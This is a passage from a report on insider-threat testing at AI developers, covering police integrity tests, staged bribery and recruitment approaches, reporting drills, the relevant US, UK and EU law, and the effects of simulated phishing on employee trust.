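Australian police forces chose targeted integrity tests, and some rejected random ones for legal, ethical and practical reasons (Prenzler and Ronken, 2001, *Police Integrity Testing in Australia*).

The best-known Australian figures come from New South Wales, where the police force had carried out 90 targeted operations by 1999. Parliament of Australia's *Integrity testing*, part of a 2011 inquiry, reports that the subjects failed 37 per cent of these and passed 27 per cent. Another 12 per cent led to further investigation, and 24 per cent were inconclusive or abandoned. Subjects therefore failed 58 per cent of the operations with a clear result. The failed tests led to 51 criminal charges, nearly half of them against civilians and police support staff. These results don't measure how many ordinary officers would have failed, because the force tested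 people only when it had intelligence about them.

More than a third of the operations were inconclusive, even with good information about whom to test and what to offer. Such operations are also expensive. The Australian Federal Police told the Parliament of Australia that a dedicated testing unit of its own would cost an estimated 8 million Australian dollars.

In 1999, Britain's police inspectorate encouraged forces to develop random tests. London's police had planned to introduce them but weakened the plan after police associations lobbied against it, The Independent reported. The force still carried out dozens of random tests for racism and dishonesty. No officer had failed by May 1999, according to *It takes pounds 100,000 to bribe a policeman* (Bennetto, 1999). Mandić and Djordjević report that London later ran only intelligence-led tests.

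The squad behind those clean results was also uncovering serious corruption. Its head told Bennetto that criminals had paid officers £50,000 or more to undermine a court case and up to £100,000 to destroy a major trial. An officer who would take a bribe from a criminal they trust may still hand in a stranger's lost wallet. Similarly, an AI researcher who ignores a crude email offering cash might listen to a former colleague with a well-funded start-up.

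### Do the tests deter misconduct?

Random tests that catch no one could still be worthwhile if they made people refuse real bribes. New York's investigators never told officers when they had passed a test, so that any odd event might be one. This seems to have influenced officers' beliefs, since a survey found that they estimated about 6,000 tests a year, roughly six times the real number. Campisi's bureau was delighted when the head of a police union threatened to warn his members about the tests and tell them always to follow the rules.

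Evidence about behaviour is weaker. Campisi said that complaints of serious misconduct and corruption had halved in ten years, even though the department had grown by 42 per cent through mergers. But the department had also introduced random drug tests and rebuilt the bureau that investigates its officers, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to integrity tests.

U4 reports that the share of tested employees in Romania who failed fell from 28 per cent in 2007–2010 to 16 per cent in 2011–2013. This may reflect deterrence, but the rate would also fall if staff got better at recognising a test. Romania uses both random and targeted tests, so targeting fewer suspects would lower the rate too.

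It is a serious problem if staff can recognise the tests. The Commission to Combat Police Corruption's *Fifth Annual Report of the Commission* (2001) found that the New York police's random test scenarios had become so routine that officers might recognise them. The department replied that even an easily recognised test deters misconduct. This is plausible if officers can't be sure of recognising every test. But people who know what the tests look like can also tell which offers are probably real. In Hungary, some traffic police reportedly began to demand bribes from more foreign drivers because they thought foreigners were less likely to be undercover officials.

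Employees at an AI developer could adapt in the same way. If every staged offer comes by email from a stranger, they may become warier of such emails but not of a friendly investor at a conference. Deterrence is therefore a reason to vary the tests and announce that they happen. However, a low failure rate is poor evidence that the tests deter people, because employees would also rarely fail tests they easily recognise.

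### False-flag operations against suspected spies

In a false-flag operation, investigators pretend to work for somebody else, often a foreign intelligence service. The FBI used one against Stewart Nozette, an American scientist who had held high-level clearances while working on government space and defence projects. He was already under suspicion because fraud investigators had learned that he had told a colleague he would go to Israel or another country and tell it everything if the US government tried to jail him.

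In September 2009 an undercover FBI employee phoned Nozette and claimed to be from Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency. Nozette agreed to help, answered questions about classified satellite systems and accepted $11,000 in cash. The FBI arrested him less than seven weeks after the call. He pleaded guilty to attempted espionage in 2011 and received a 13-year sentence in 2012. The US authorities did not accuse Israel of wrongdoing.

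More recently, in May 2025, the FBI arrested Nathan Laatsch, who worked in the insider-threat division of the US Defense Intelligence Agency. Prosecutors alleged that he had offered classified information to a friendly foreign government before an FBI agent posed as that government's representative.

These operations show that some people will sell secrets to a stranger, but they are a poor model for testing a company's staff. The FBI had specific grounds for suspicion and the legal authority to investigate, and it was gathering evidence for a court. A company that sends fake spies to 200 unsuspected researchers has no such grounds, authority or purpose, and it may also face legal problems over entrapment and employment law. If it has real grounds to suspect someone of espionage, its own false-flag operation could alert the suspect and spoil a police investigation.

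A company that suspects a leak can sometimes test for it without offering the suspect anything. The Australian inquiry gives the example of putting false information in a database where a suspected leaker will see it, then checking whether the suspect passes it on. The suspect still has to decide to leak, find a recipient and make contact, so the result is better evidence of what they do unprompted than a test that makes them an offer.

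### What real offers look like

Real offers differ widely in price, speed and sophistication. One of the best documented began in July 2020, when a Russian man, Egor Kriuchkov, contacted a Tesla employee he knew slightly. According to US prosecutors, he travelled to Nevada and took the employee and some friends on a trip to Lake Tahoe before proposing that the employee help install malware on the company's network. The proposed payment started at $500,000 and rose to $1 million. The employee told Tesla, Tesla told the FBI, and the employee then helped the FBI record further meetings. Kriuchkov pleaded guilty in 2021.

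Criminals succeeded with much smaller sums at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. In May 2025 the company disclosed that they had bribed support agents outside the United States to copy customer data. The breach affected nearly 70,000 customers. A lawsuit alleges that one agent, who worked for a contractor, photographed customers' accounts for $200 a picture.

In July 2025, a stranger on the messaging app Signal offered the BBC's cyber correspondent, Joe Tidy, 15 per cent of a future ransom if he gave criminals access to his work laptop. They later raised this to 25 per cent. Tidy told a senior editor and kept the conversation going to learn more. When he stalled, the criminals bombarded his phone with login requests, and the BBC temporarily cut off his access to its systems.

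Technology firms have continued to face such offers. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike confirmed that it had dismissed an insider who shared pictures of his computer screen with outsiders. Hackers said they had agreed to pay him $25,000 for access. At AI companies, an approach may look more like career advancement than bribery, as in the alleged attempt to recruit the OpenAI engineer.

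These cases suggest ways to make a test more realistic. Tidy and the Tesla employee received their offers through private messages, so a fake email to a work address would miss the most likely route. The Coinbase breach shows that a programme should include contractors and support staff, who may earn little but have access to a great deal of information. Because legitimate recruiters often contact staff at AI developers, at least some staged approaches should start as a job or consulting offer and become improper only later, for example by asking about an employer's unreleased model.

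Contacting employees on their private phones without permission would be intrusive. The company could instead ask for volunteers who agree that they may receive a staged approach on a private account sometime in the next year. Volunteers would probably be more alert than their colleagues, so their reporting rate would overstate the rate for the whole company.

The cases also show that continuing to talk to a recruiter is a bad measure of disloyalty. Tidy kept talking to the criminals after their offer, and the Tesla employee kept meeting Kriuchkov. An integrity test based only on their replies might have flagged both of them, even though they had reported the offers.

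### Why most people flagged would be innocent

Even a fairly accurate integrity test would mostly flag innocent people, because very few employees would sell secrets. For example, a company might stage an offer to all 5,000 of its staff, five of whom would sell secrets. If the test catches 80 per cent of the would-be sellers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, it will flag four would-be sellers and about 250 innocent people.

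The test flags four of the five sellers, along with about 250 of the other 4,995 employees. The company would have to investigate all 254, only 1.6 per cent of whom would sell secrets, and the fifth seller would be among the 4,746 who passed.

An error rate of 5 per cent is plausible, because some people would mistake the staged offer for legitimate consulting work, some would keep talking to a suspicious stranger out of curiosity, and some would mean to report the message but forget.

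The assumption of five sellers in 5,000 may be too high. In 1998, courts convicted 28 of the 136,285 police officers in England, Wales and Northern Ireland of corruption-related offences, or about one in 4,900, according to HM Inspectorate of Constabulary's *Police Integrity* (1999). Convictions exclude officers who were never caught, so the true share was presumably higher. But with one seller in 5,000 instead of five, only about 0.3 per cent of the people flagged would be real sellers.

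Now suppose the company has good evidence pointing to a group of 20 people, four of whom would sell secrets. The same test would flag about three of the four and one of the 16 others, so about 80 per cent of its flags would be correct. The test is no more accurate than before, but more of its flags are correct because the company began with evidence about whom to test. This probably explains much of the gap between random and targeted tests in New York.

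Testing the 254 flagged people again would help only if the second test's mistakes were independent of the first's. Both tests may wrongly flag an employee who is curious about strange offers or thinks they are legitimate.

### What failing a staged offer shows

It is also hard to decide who counts as a would-be seller. Someone who accepts a staged offer has shown only that they would accept that offer from that tester on that day. The tester supplied a buyer, a price and a way to deliver the goods. Without these, the employee might never have looked for a buyer or been found by a real recruiter.

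Supporters of integrity tests can reply that foreign states and criminals do make such offers, so it is useful to know who would accept. In 2023 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that Chinese agents had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. If employees at an AI developer can expect a real approach eventually, those who would accept one are a risk even if they would never seek it out.

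Whether a company can test for this depends partly on whether willingness to sell secrets is a lasting trait. If it is, a well-designed test could in principle detect it. If it depends more on circumstances such as a debt, a grievance or a sick relative, passing a test in March would be weak evidence of how someone would act in September. The company would have to keep testing people, preferably while they were experiencing such difficulties.

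Passing a test is also weak evidence that an employee would resist a patient recruiter. Intelligence officers may spend months on friendship, flattery and harmless favours before asking for anything secret, and the coercion that RAND describes begins with a small request. Someone who would reject a blunt offer of $50,000 might still be drawn in this way. Testers in New York staged quarrels for weeks, which shows that a test can build up slowly, but they did so for a suspect. A company could hardly afford to do the same for every researcher, and a tester who spent months befriending an innocent employee could do real harm.

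Staged offers are therefore most realistic when they imitate quick criminal bribery, like the approach to Tidy, and least realistic when they imitate the slow recruitment by states that worries AI developers most. A company shouldn't dismiss or promote anyone based on their response to a staged offer.

### Why reporting rates are more useful

A company can learn much more from whether employees report a staged recruitment approach than from whether they accept it. Suppose it sends one to 200 of its 5,000 staff, chosen at random. If five employees in the company would sell secrets, there is an 82 per cent chance that none of them is in the sample. An integrity test would then identify none of them, but the company could still learn from a reporting drill whether each person who read the message reported it.

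Reporting also protects a company against employees who would accept a recruiter's offer. Recruiters often try several people, and a single report can alert the company to the whole campaign. If a recruiter approaches ten employees and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 40 per cent. If each has a 30 per cent chance, it is 97 per cent. The calculation assumes that people decide independently, which is too optimistic if they share doubts about the security team. Reporting also doesn't help if the recruiter approaches only one person and that person accepts.

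A failure to report is much easier to fix than a willingness to sell secrets. If employees say they didn't know whom to tell, the company can give them a single contact. If they thought the offer was too trivial to report, it can show them examples of what to report. The company can do this without deciding whether anyone is disloyal, so it can avoid the false accusations in the base-rate example.

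Moldova's experience suggests that reporting can rise quickly once testing begins. The country began testing public officials in August 2014. Officials reported 18 bribe offers and other attempts at improper influence in the seven and a half months before that, and 158 in the remaining four and a half months of the year, according to U4. The monthly rate rose from about two to 35. DCAF gives a much smaller rise of 58 per cent in internal reports of corruption, which may be a different measure.

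Some of the 158 reports may have been about the testers' own offers, so the rise doesn't show how many more real bribe offers were reported. Moldova also warned officials about the tests and held 472 training sessions on how to respond to bribe offers. An AI developer could start with similar training and a clear reporting channel, then use drills to see whether they work.

The company should count only people who saw the approach, to avoid New York's problem with unnoticed bait. If 140 of 200 employees in a hypothetical drill read the message and 42 report it, the reporting rate is 30 per cent (42 of 140), not 21 per cent (42 of 200). The margin of error runs from about 23 to 38 per cent. A rise to 35 per cent in the next drill could easily be chance, but a rise to 50 per cent would be unlikely to be.

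The time to the first report matters as much as the reporting rate. If the first of the 42 reports arrives after ten minutes, the security team could warn everyone else right away, whereas a three-week delay would give a real recruiter time to make progress with an employee. The company should also check what happened to each report, because employees who hear nothing back may not report again.

Reporting rates can mislead too. Employees who suspect a drill may report the staged message to look diligent but keep quiet about a real offer that interests them. Others may forward every message from a recruiter, which would overwhelm the security team. The company can check whether employees are reporting only drills by tracking how many genuine approaches they report between drills. If drill results improve while reports of genuine approaches stay at zero, staff have probably learned to recognise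 the drill.

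## What does the law allow?

A company can usually test its own computers, offices and staff if someone with the authority to approve the test has done so in writing. Testing people carries more legal risk than testing systems. Copying a dummy file with permission carries little risk, but secretly recording a phone call with a researcher in California may be a crime.

Courts have often ruled on police stings and data theft but seldom on simulated insider exercises, so some of the relevant rules are settled and others must be inferred from cases on other subjects.

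### The arrest of two testers in Iowa

In the early hours of 11 September 2019, Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn set off an alarm in the Dallas County courthouse in Iowa. They worked for Coalfire, a security company that the state's court administration had hired to test its buildings and computers. They waited for the police and showed them a letter of authorisation, with phone numbers for state employees who could confirm it. According to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity, the deputies seemed satisfied until the county sheriff arrived.

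The contract allowed the testers to pose as staff and enter restricted areas, but not to force doors open. The testers had told the deputies that they used a tool on the front door, and the sheriff thought this broke that rule. One person named in the letter didn't answer the phone. Another said he didn't believe the men had permission for physical break-ins. The testers spent nearly 24 hours in jail, accused of burglary, a felony. Prosecutors later reduced the charge to trespass and dropped it in January 2020.

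The state courts had ordered the test, but the county provided the building's security. An outside law firm's report, described by the Associated Press (2019), found the contract ambiguous about testing after business hours. It was also unclear whether the court system's authority extended beyond courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers. The greatest problem, according to the report, was the failure to consider the counties. Iowa's chief justice then banned physical break-ins and after-hours entry by testers. He also ordered that a lawyer review every testing contract and that the court administrator consult sheriffs and building security before approving one.

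The testers sued the county and the sheriff, and settled in January 2026 for $600,000, according to their lawyer (Diaz, 2026, *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*). De Mercurio and Wynn (2026) said in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* that the settlement confirmed their work was authorised. But a settlement is not a ruling, so the case sets no precedent for future testers. The money came more than six years after the arrests. Coalfire's chief executive expected the arrests to stay in a federal database permanently.

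### What written permission must cover

An AI developer that rents its offices could repeat Iowa's mistake about ownership. The landlord may employ the guards and control the lobby, so the developer's authorization might not cover a tester who enters there. The developer should get the landlord's written consent, and a lawyer should check who controls each building and system before anyone signs the authorization.

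The permission must also be clear to someone who has never seen it before, even in the middle of the night. The testers and the sheriff disagreed about what "force open" meant. The rules of engagement should say whether a tester may open a locked door without damaging it, and at what hours. At least two people who have read the rules, ideally the trusted agents, should be ready to answer the phone throughout the test.

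Coalfire's client had not wanted it to warn the local police. Coalfire's chief executive told KrebsOnSecurity that the company would probably insist on a warning in future, at least when testing public bodies. A private company could tell one senior police officer and still keep the exercise secret from its own staff.

Diaz says the court administration did its best to distance itself from the testers after the arrests, and that it was legally immune from being sued. A tester's contract should therefore require the client to confirm promptly that it permitted the test, and to pay for a lawyer if something goes wrong. Chris Nickerson, who runs another testing firm, instead criticised Coalfire's planning and contract management, and said that testing firms should explain such pitfalls to their customers.

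### Employee accounts and US hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US statute that applies to tests on computers. It prohibits using a computer without authorisation or going beyond authorised access, and it allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits.

The leading case, *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), began with something close to an integrity test. In a sting, a police sergeant accepted money to look up a licence plate in a police database, though department policy allowed searches only for police work. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had not broken the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database and his motive made no difference. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) gives the example of a user who is allowed to open Folder Y but not Folder X. The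 user can open Folder Y for a bad reason without breaking the CFAA, but may break it by getting into Folder X.

An employee who accepts a staged offer and fetches a file they are allowed to open has probably not broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Other laws still apply to a real thief, and the Congressional Research Service lists those on trade secrets, wire fraud and espionage.

For the tester, the important point is who grants access. In *NRA Group v. Durenleau*, a federal appeals court held in 2025 that employees are authorised to use a computer when their employer approves their access to it. An employee at home with COVID had asked a colleague to log in with her password and email her a spreadsheet of passwords. Both had broken company policy, but the court held that a current employee who breaks such a policy does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) unless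 there is evidence of hacking through code. The amended opinion appears in an appendix to NRA Group's *Application for Recall and Stay of the Mandate* (2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026 (Mealey's, *High Court Denies Debt Firm's Petition In CFAA Suit Against Ex-Workers*, 2026).

A tester whose account the company has approved thus has a strong legal position while using it as agreed. The law is less clear if the rules of engagement put a folder off limits but the account can still open it. *Van Buren* left open whether a written limit alone can make access unauthorized. *Durenleau* resolves this only for current employees, and only in the states covered by the court that decided it, which do not include California. An outside tester may not get the same protection. The company can avoid the problem by also blocking such folders technically. The rules should also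 specify whether testers may use passwords they find, since those may open systems that nobody meant to include in the test.

### Borrowed passwords and other companies' systems

A cooperating employee cannot authorise an outside tester on their own. David Nosal had left a recruitment firm, and his partners, whose logins the firm had cancelled, used the password of his former assistant, who still worked there. In 2016, the appeals court that covers California upheld Nosal's conviction and said that only the computer's owner could grant access.

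*United States v. Nosal (Nosal II)* (2017), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that the court went further than necessary. The comment would distinguish outsiders whom the owner has banned, like Nosal's partners, from those the owner has never considered, who could rely on an employee's permission. A week after the Nosal ruling, another panel of the same court took a similar approach, holding that Facebook's users could let another company into their accounts until Facebook told that company to stop. A tester shouldn't depend on this distinction when the company can issue an account in its own name.

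These cases suggest, but don't directly decide, that an AI developer can't authorise an attack on a supplier's computers just because it has an account there. The developer is in the assistant's position, and the supplier is the owner. Amazon, Microsoft and Google publish rules that let cloud customers test their own accounts but not the shared systems underneath. For other suppliers, the developer should get written consent that names the systems and dates.

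In 2022 the Department of Justice announced that federal prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy is a poor substitute for permission because it doesn't bind county prosecutors like those in Iowa or prevent a private lawsuit.

### Recording calls and reading messages

According to the Department of Justice's *Exceptions to the Prohibitions*, US federal law allows a tester who takes part in a conversation to record it without telling the other person, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Some states are stricter. The California Penal Code's *Section 632* (2024) requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to a recording. California also separately bans recording calls that involve a mobile or cordless phone. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, the state's Supreme Court has ruled that this ban applies to people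 on the call as well as to eavesdroppers.

A tester who phones a researcher in San Francisco with a staged job offer should therefore take notes instead of recording the call. Software that records a tester's screen may also accidentally record a meeting through the laptop's microphone, so the company should turn the microphone off. The inert boxes suggested earlier for testing how fast staff find listening devices in meeting rooms avoid this problem because they record nothing.

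Companies have much more freedom to examine messages on systems they provide, particularly if they have told staff about the monitoring, than to examine an employee's personal email. This applies even if the employee has left a personal account open on a work laptop, so the rules of engagement should require testers to close the account without reading anything.

### Entrapment and random tests of virtue

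In US law, entrapment is a defence to a criminal charge and concerns what the government did, though an employee who accepts a staged bribe may also feel entrapped. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), government agencies had written to a Nebraska farmer for more than two years under the names of invented organisations, until he ordered illegal child pornography. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he was already disposed to commit the crime when the government first approached him.

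A private employer doesn't have to prove this before dismissing someone. Most US employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. But if the police direct the test, the tester might count as an agent of the government, and an employee on trial could then raise entrapment as a defense.

English law treats entrapment as an abuse of the court's process, not as a defence. In *R v Looseley* (2001), the House of Lords upheld the conviction of a dealer who had readily sold heroin to an undercover officer. It also held that a judge had been entitled to stop the trial of another man, because undercover officers had repeatedly pressed him to find them heroin and tempted him with cheap contraband cigarettes. Police may offer someone an ordinary opportunity to commit a crime they reasonably suspect, but should not test people's virtue at random without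 good reason.

*Looseley* is about the police and doesn't prohibit a company from running random integrity tests. In a 2006 case, the High Court held that a regulator was wrong to drop disciplinary proceedings against a doctor after a journalist had posed as a patient to get a false sick note. The court's reason was that misconduct by someone outside the state has to be much more serious than misconduct by the state to justify stopping proceedings. Still, a British employment tribunal has to decide whether a dismissal was reasonable. It could well ask why a company tempted someone it had no reason to suspect, though this is an inference, not a rule from *Looseley*.

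US federal law forbids discrimination by national origin. If a US company worried about Chinese espionage sent staged offers only to staff of Chinese origin, its list of targets would be strong evidence of such discrimination. The company should instead choose people at random, by their access, or because of specific evidence about their conduct.

### When an offer could itself be a bribe

Many US states make it a crime to bribe a private company's employee. California's law applies when the employee takes the money without the employer's knowledge or consent, and New York's applies when the employer has not consented. A company that stages the offer has consented to it, so the tester probably does not break these laws, though few if any courts have considered this.

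Simulated bribes are legally riskier in Britain. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a person commits an offence by offering someone money, intending to get them to do their job improperly. The employer's consent does not fully protect the tester, and the Act gives a special defence only to the intelligence services and the armed forces. A tester could argue that they never intended any improper act because they would have stopped the employee from carrying it out. That argument sounds reasonable, but it is untested, and a company would be unwise to rely on it. A suspicious invitation to talk is enough to test whether employees report approaches, so the exercise can stop there. In either country, no money or real secrets should change hands.

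### Lie detectors

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private US employers from asking employees to take a polygraph test or using the results, though government agencies may do both. A company that finds staged offers too ambiguous therefore generally cannot question its researchers with a polygraph instead. The Act makes a narrow exception for investigating a specific loss, such as a theft or industrial espionage, when the employer reasonably suspects the employee. A staged theft causes no real loss, so a failed exercise would probably not qualify.

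The ban also covers similar devices used to judge a person's honesty, so it may apply to the eye-tracking software described earlier, which flags people as possible insiders based on their gaze. No court appears to have decided whether it does. In the EU, the AI Act bans most uses of AI to infer employees' emotions at work, which would rule out many detectors that look for signs of stress in someone's face or voice.

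### Talk about pay and working conditions

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees in the US when they act together to improve their pay or working conditions, even if they have no union. It does not cover supervisors. Employers may not spy on such activity or give employees the impression that they are.

An insider exercise could break this rule by accident. A tester with a new engineer's account might find a chat channel where colleagues compare salaries or draft a joint letter to management. The rules of engagement should put such channels off limits, and the tester should leave their contents out of the report. It is less certain how far the Act protects staff who campaign together about the dangers of AI to the public, since the Act concerns their interests as employees. A company should treat those discussions as off limits too, because it doesn't need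 to read them to test its folder permissions.

### Stricter rules in Britain and the EU

US developers with offices in Europe need a stronger justification for testing staff there. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the similar UK law, a company must have a lawful basis for handling information about its employees. It would usually rely on its legitimate interests, which means it must identify a genuine purpose, show that the test is necessary for that purpose, and weigh the purpose against the employees' interests. Consent is rarely a sound alternative, since employees may feel unable to refuse their employer.

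Suppose a developer sends a staged job offer to 100 of its London staff to see whether they report suspicious offers. If it keeps only the number who reported the offer, it holds little sensitive information after the drill. Recording the name of everyone who seemed tempted would be much harder to justify, because the company doesn't need those names to improve its training.

Companies must carry out a data-protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people. Secret monitoring of employees normally requires one. The assessment should explain why a less intrusive test would not work, who will see the results and when the company will delete them.

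The European Court of Human Rights has accepted secret monitoring in some circumstances. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), a supermarket that had found large unexplained losses hid cameras above its tills and dismissed the employees it filmed stealing. The court found no violation of their privacy rights. It relied on the reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct, the size of the losses and the short period of filming, and it warned that the slightest suspicion would not be enough. A random integrity test starts with no suspicion, so this case gives it little support.

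Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, expects employers to use covert monitoring only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspected crime or gross misconduct, with approval from senior management and strict limits on time and scope. Its guidance covers monitoring in general, but a covert insider exercise would often fall within it. A company can reduce the secrecy by telling all staff that it runs drills, without saying when.

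In some countries the company also has to involve employees' representatives. German works councils have a right of co-determination over technical systems that can monitor staff behaviour, so a company generally can't introduce such a system without the council's agreement or a decision by an arbitration body. The council can agree to the programme in advance, including the permitted methods and what happens to the results, without knowing the date of each test.

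### Whistleblowers and staged approaches

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of advanced models to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties". An insider exercise is one way to check that this protection works, though the law doesn't require one.

SB 53 also bars developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing serious safety risks who report dangers or violations. These employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Staff in other roles can often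 rely on an older California law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the government.

Federal law gives some protection too. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a person may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) bars anyone from impeding people who want to tell its staff about possible securities violations. In May 2025, senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would cover reports of security lapses that could allow the theft of AI technology. The bill might therefore protect an employee who revealed that a developer had ignored a failed insider exercise.

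The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in many fields, and the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. British law protects workers who disclose wrongdoing in the public interest, usually to their employer or a regulator. It also protects disclosures to the press, but under stricter conditions.

These laws make some realistic disguises unsuitable for testers:

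- **Regulators.** Pretending to be a US federal official can be a crime in itself. If a company disciplined someone for talking to a fake SEC investigator, colleagues might hesitate to talk to a real one.
- **Union organisers.** A fake organiser would learn who was interested in a union, which comes close to the spying that US labour law forbids.
- **Journalists.** Posing as a reporter is not usually a crime, but US labour law often protects employees who talk to the press about their working conditions. The exercise would also give management a list of people willing to speak to reporters.

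Real recruiters do not respect these limits. A spy could easily claim to be a journalist, for example. A company can explain this in training, but if it staged such an approach, it could not easily tell employees who would betray secrets from those who wanted to report a danger. A fake consulting offer from an invented investment firm avoids most of this problem.

An employee might respond to the staged offer by contacting a lawyer, a regulator or the company's anonymous channel. If the company learns of this, it should count it as a report, never as a failure to follow procedure. It shouldn't try to find out who used the anonymous channel, even to make its reporting rate more accurate.

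### Main legal risks by test design

| Test design | Main legal risk | Usual safeguard | How settled the law is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee-level access to the company's own systems | Going beyond the permission given | Company-issued account; written limits backed by technical ones | Owner can authorise access: settled. Limits that exist only in writing: partly open |
| Test that reaches a cloud provider or supplier | No permission from the system's owner | Provider's published testing rules or its written consent | Inference from cases about borrowed passwords |
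| Physical entry or badge test | Arrest for trespass or burglary | Landlord's consent, precise methods and hours, contacts who answer | Need for valid permission: settled |
| Staged phone call or meeting | Illegal recording | Written notes only | Settled in California; varies by state |
| Cooperating employee plays a thief | Spying on colleagues' protected discussions | Signed instructions; off-limits chat channels | Ban on such spying: settled. Its use in exercises: inference |
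| Reporting drill | Deterring whistleblowers; excessive data collection in Europe | Commercial disguise; totals instead of names | Mostly inference |
| Integrity test with an illicit offer | Bribery law in Britain; unfair dismissal; discrimination | Specific suspicion, legal review, no payment | Mostly inference |
| Lie-detector test after a failed exercise | US ban on most private use | Ordinary interview instead | General ban: settled. Use after a staged theft: inference |

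## What do these tests do to trust, and when are they ethical?

A company can test its systems with little harm to trust if the people who play the insider have agreed to it. Secretly testing staff is harder to justify. Secretly tempting them is the hardest to justify, because the company deceives people it has no reason to suspect and learns little that it can safely act on.

Researchers have barely measured what covert insider exercises do to trust. The closest evidence comes from simulated phishing emails that companies send to their own staff. Many employees approve of these tests, though some feel worse after failing one. The training that usually follows a failure does little good.

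### What happens to employees who fail a phishing test

In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months, during which each received eight simulated phishing emails. Half of the employees saw a training page if they fell for an email, for example by entering a password, and the other half did not. The half with the training page fell for more emails, 2,730 (roughly 4.6 per cent of those sent to them) against 2,155 (roughly 3.7 per cent).

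A false sense of security may explain this. In a later questionnaire, which only 151 people completed, 43 per cent of those who remembered the training page said it had made them feel safe. However, employees kept reporting suspicious emails at a steady rate for all 15 months, so repeated tests apparently did not reduce their willingness to help.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested phishing training on 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health over eight months. Training lowered the failure rate by an average of only 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email had a much larger effect. Fewer than 2 per cent of recipients clicked on a fake message about their Outlook password, but 31 per cent clicked on one about holiday policy. By the end, 56 per cent of employees had clicked on at least one email. Failing such a test is therefore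 weak evidence that someone is careless, since most people eventually fail and the failure rate depends largely on which emails the tester chooses.

*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller trial that helps to explain what little benefit there is. Over six weeks, 4,554 employees received three test emails. Training worked mainly by reminding people of the threat, and a simple warning about the consequences of failing again worked as well as the training material. Employees got the warning or the material only after failing a test, so the trial can't show whether a reminder without any deception would work as well, but a company could try one first.

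The best measurements of how employees feel come from *Simulated Stress* (Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 408 employees of a manufacturer with more than 16,000 staff just after they had clicked on a simulated phishing email or reported it. Those who had clicked rated their stress at 5.40 out of 10, compared with 3.39 for those who had reported it, and were less confident that they would recognise phishing in future.

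This does not prove that failing is stressful. The people who clicked were about as stressed as on their average working day, which they rated at 5.50, and said they felt only slightly more stressed than a few minutes earlier. Those who reported the email were well below their usual 4.81, perhaps because they had just seen a message congratulating them. Stressed people may also be more likely to click.

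Averages can hide serious harm to a few people. One employee who clicked wrote, "I now feel worthless within the company". Yet of the 268 people who gave usable written answers, 84 per cent thought the campaign effective. Only about 5 per cent of those who had clicked or reported filled in the survey, and the angriest may have been the least willing to respond. The survey also did not measure trust in the employer. Schöps and colleagues mention damage to trust only as a hypothesis put forward by other researchers.

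### Fake bonuses

Phishing tests have caused the most anger when the bait was money that staff had reason to hope for. In December 2020 GoDaddy, a US company that sells web addresses, emailed employees about a $650 holiday bonus and asked for their personal details. About 500 people responded. Two days later they learned they had failed a phishing test and would have to retake security training. After a public backlash, GoDaddy apologised to staff for being insensitive.

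West Midlands Trains, a British rail operator, made a similar mistake in 2021 with a fake email about a payment for work during the pandemic. Some of its staff had caught COVID-19 at work and one had died, according to ITPro's *How to patch your security without unravelling the relationship with your staff*.

Although both companies could have argued that criminals use the same bait, a fake bonus offer from an employer feels like a broken promise because the employer, unlike a criminal, has bonuses to give. At an AI developer, the equivalent would be a fake share grant, a fake offer of visa help, or a fake allocation of computing time to a researcher who has been requesting it for months.

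### Deceiving staff face to face

A tester who talks a colleague into unlocking a door exploits that person's helpfulness, and the colleague may be slower to help the next stranger who really needs it. Dimkov, van Cleeff and colleagues warn in *Two methodologies for physical penetration testing using social engineering* that such tests can upset employees, violate their privacy and damage their trust in the organisation.

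Dimkov and colleagues propose that a test should be realistic but also respectful, and should not make employees less productive. The company should be able to repeat it and learn from the written results. Realism and respect conflict because a more convincing deception may upset more people. They offer two methods for tests in which someone tries to take an object such as a laptop. In one, the person responsible for the object knows about the test, and only the people around them are deceived. In the other, that person doesn't know either.

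For most purposes at an AI developer, it is better to tell the owner of the targeted item about the test in advance. If a tester is checking whether anyone challenges a stranger carrying a laptop out of the research area, the researcher who owns the laptop can agree beforehand. The company still learns how colleagues and guards respond, and the researcher doesn't spend an afternoon believing that they have lost confidential work. The owner needs to be unaware only if the company is testing how quickly owners report a loss.

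### Do well-treated employees pose less risk?

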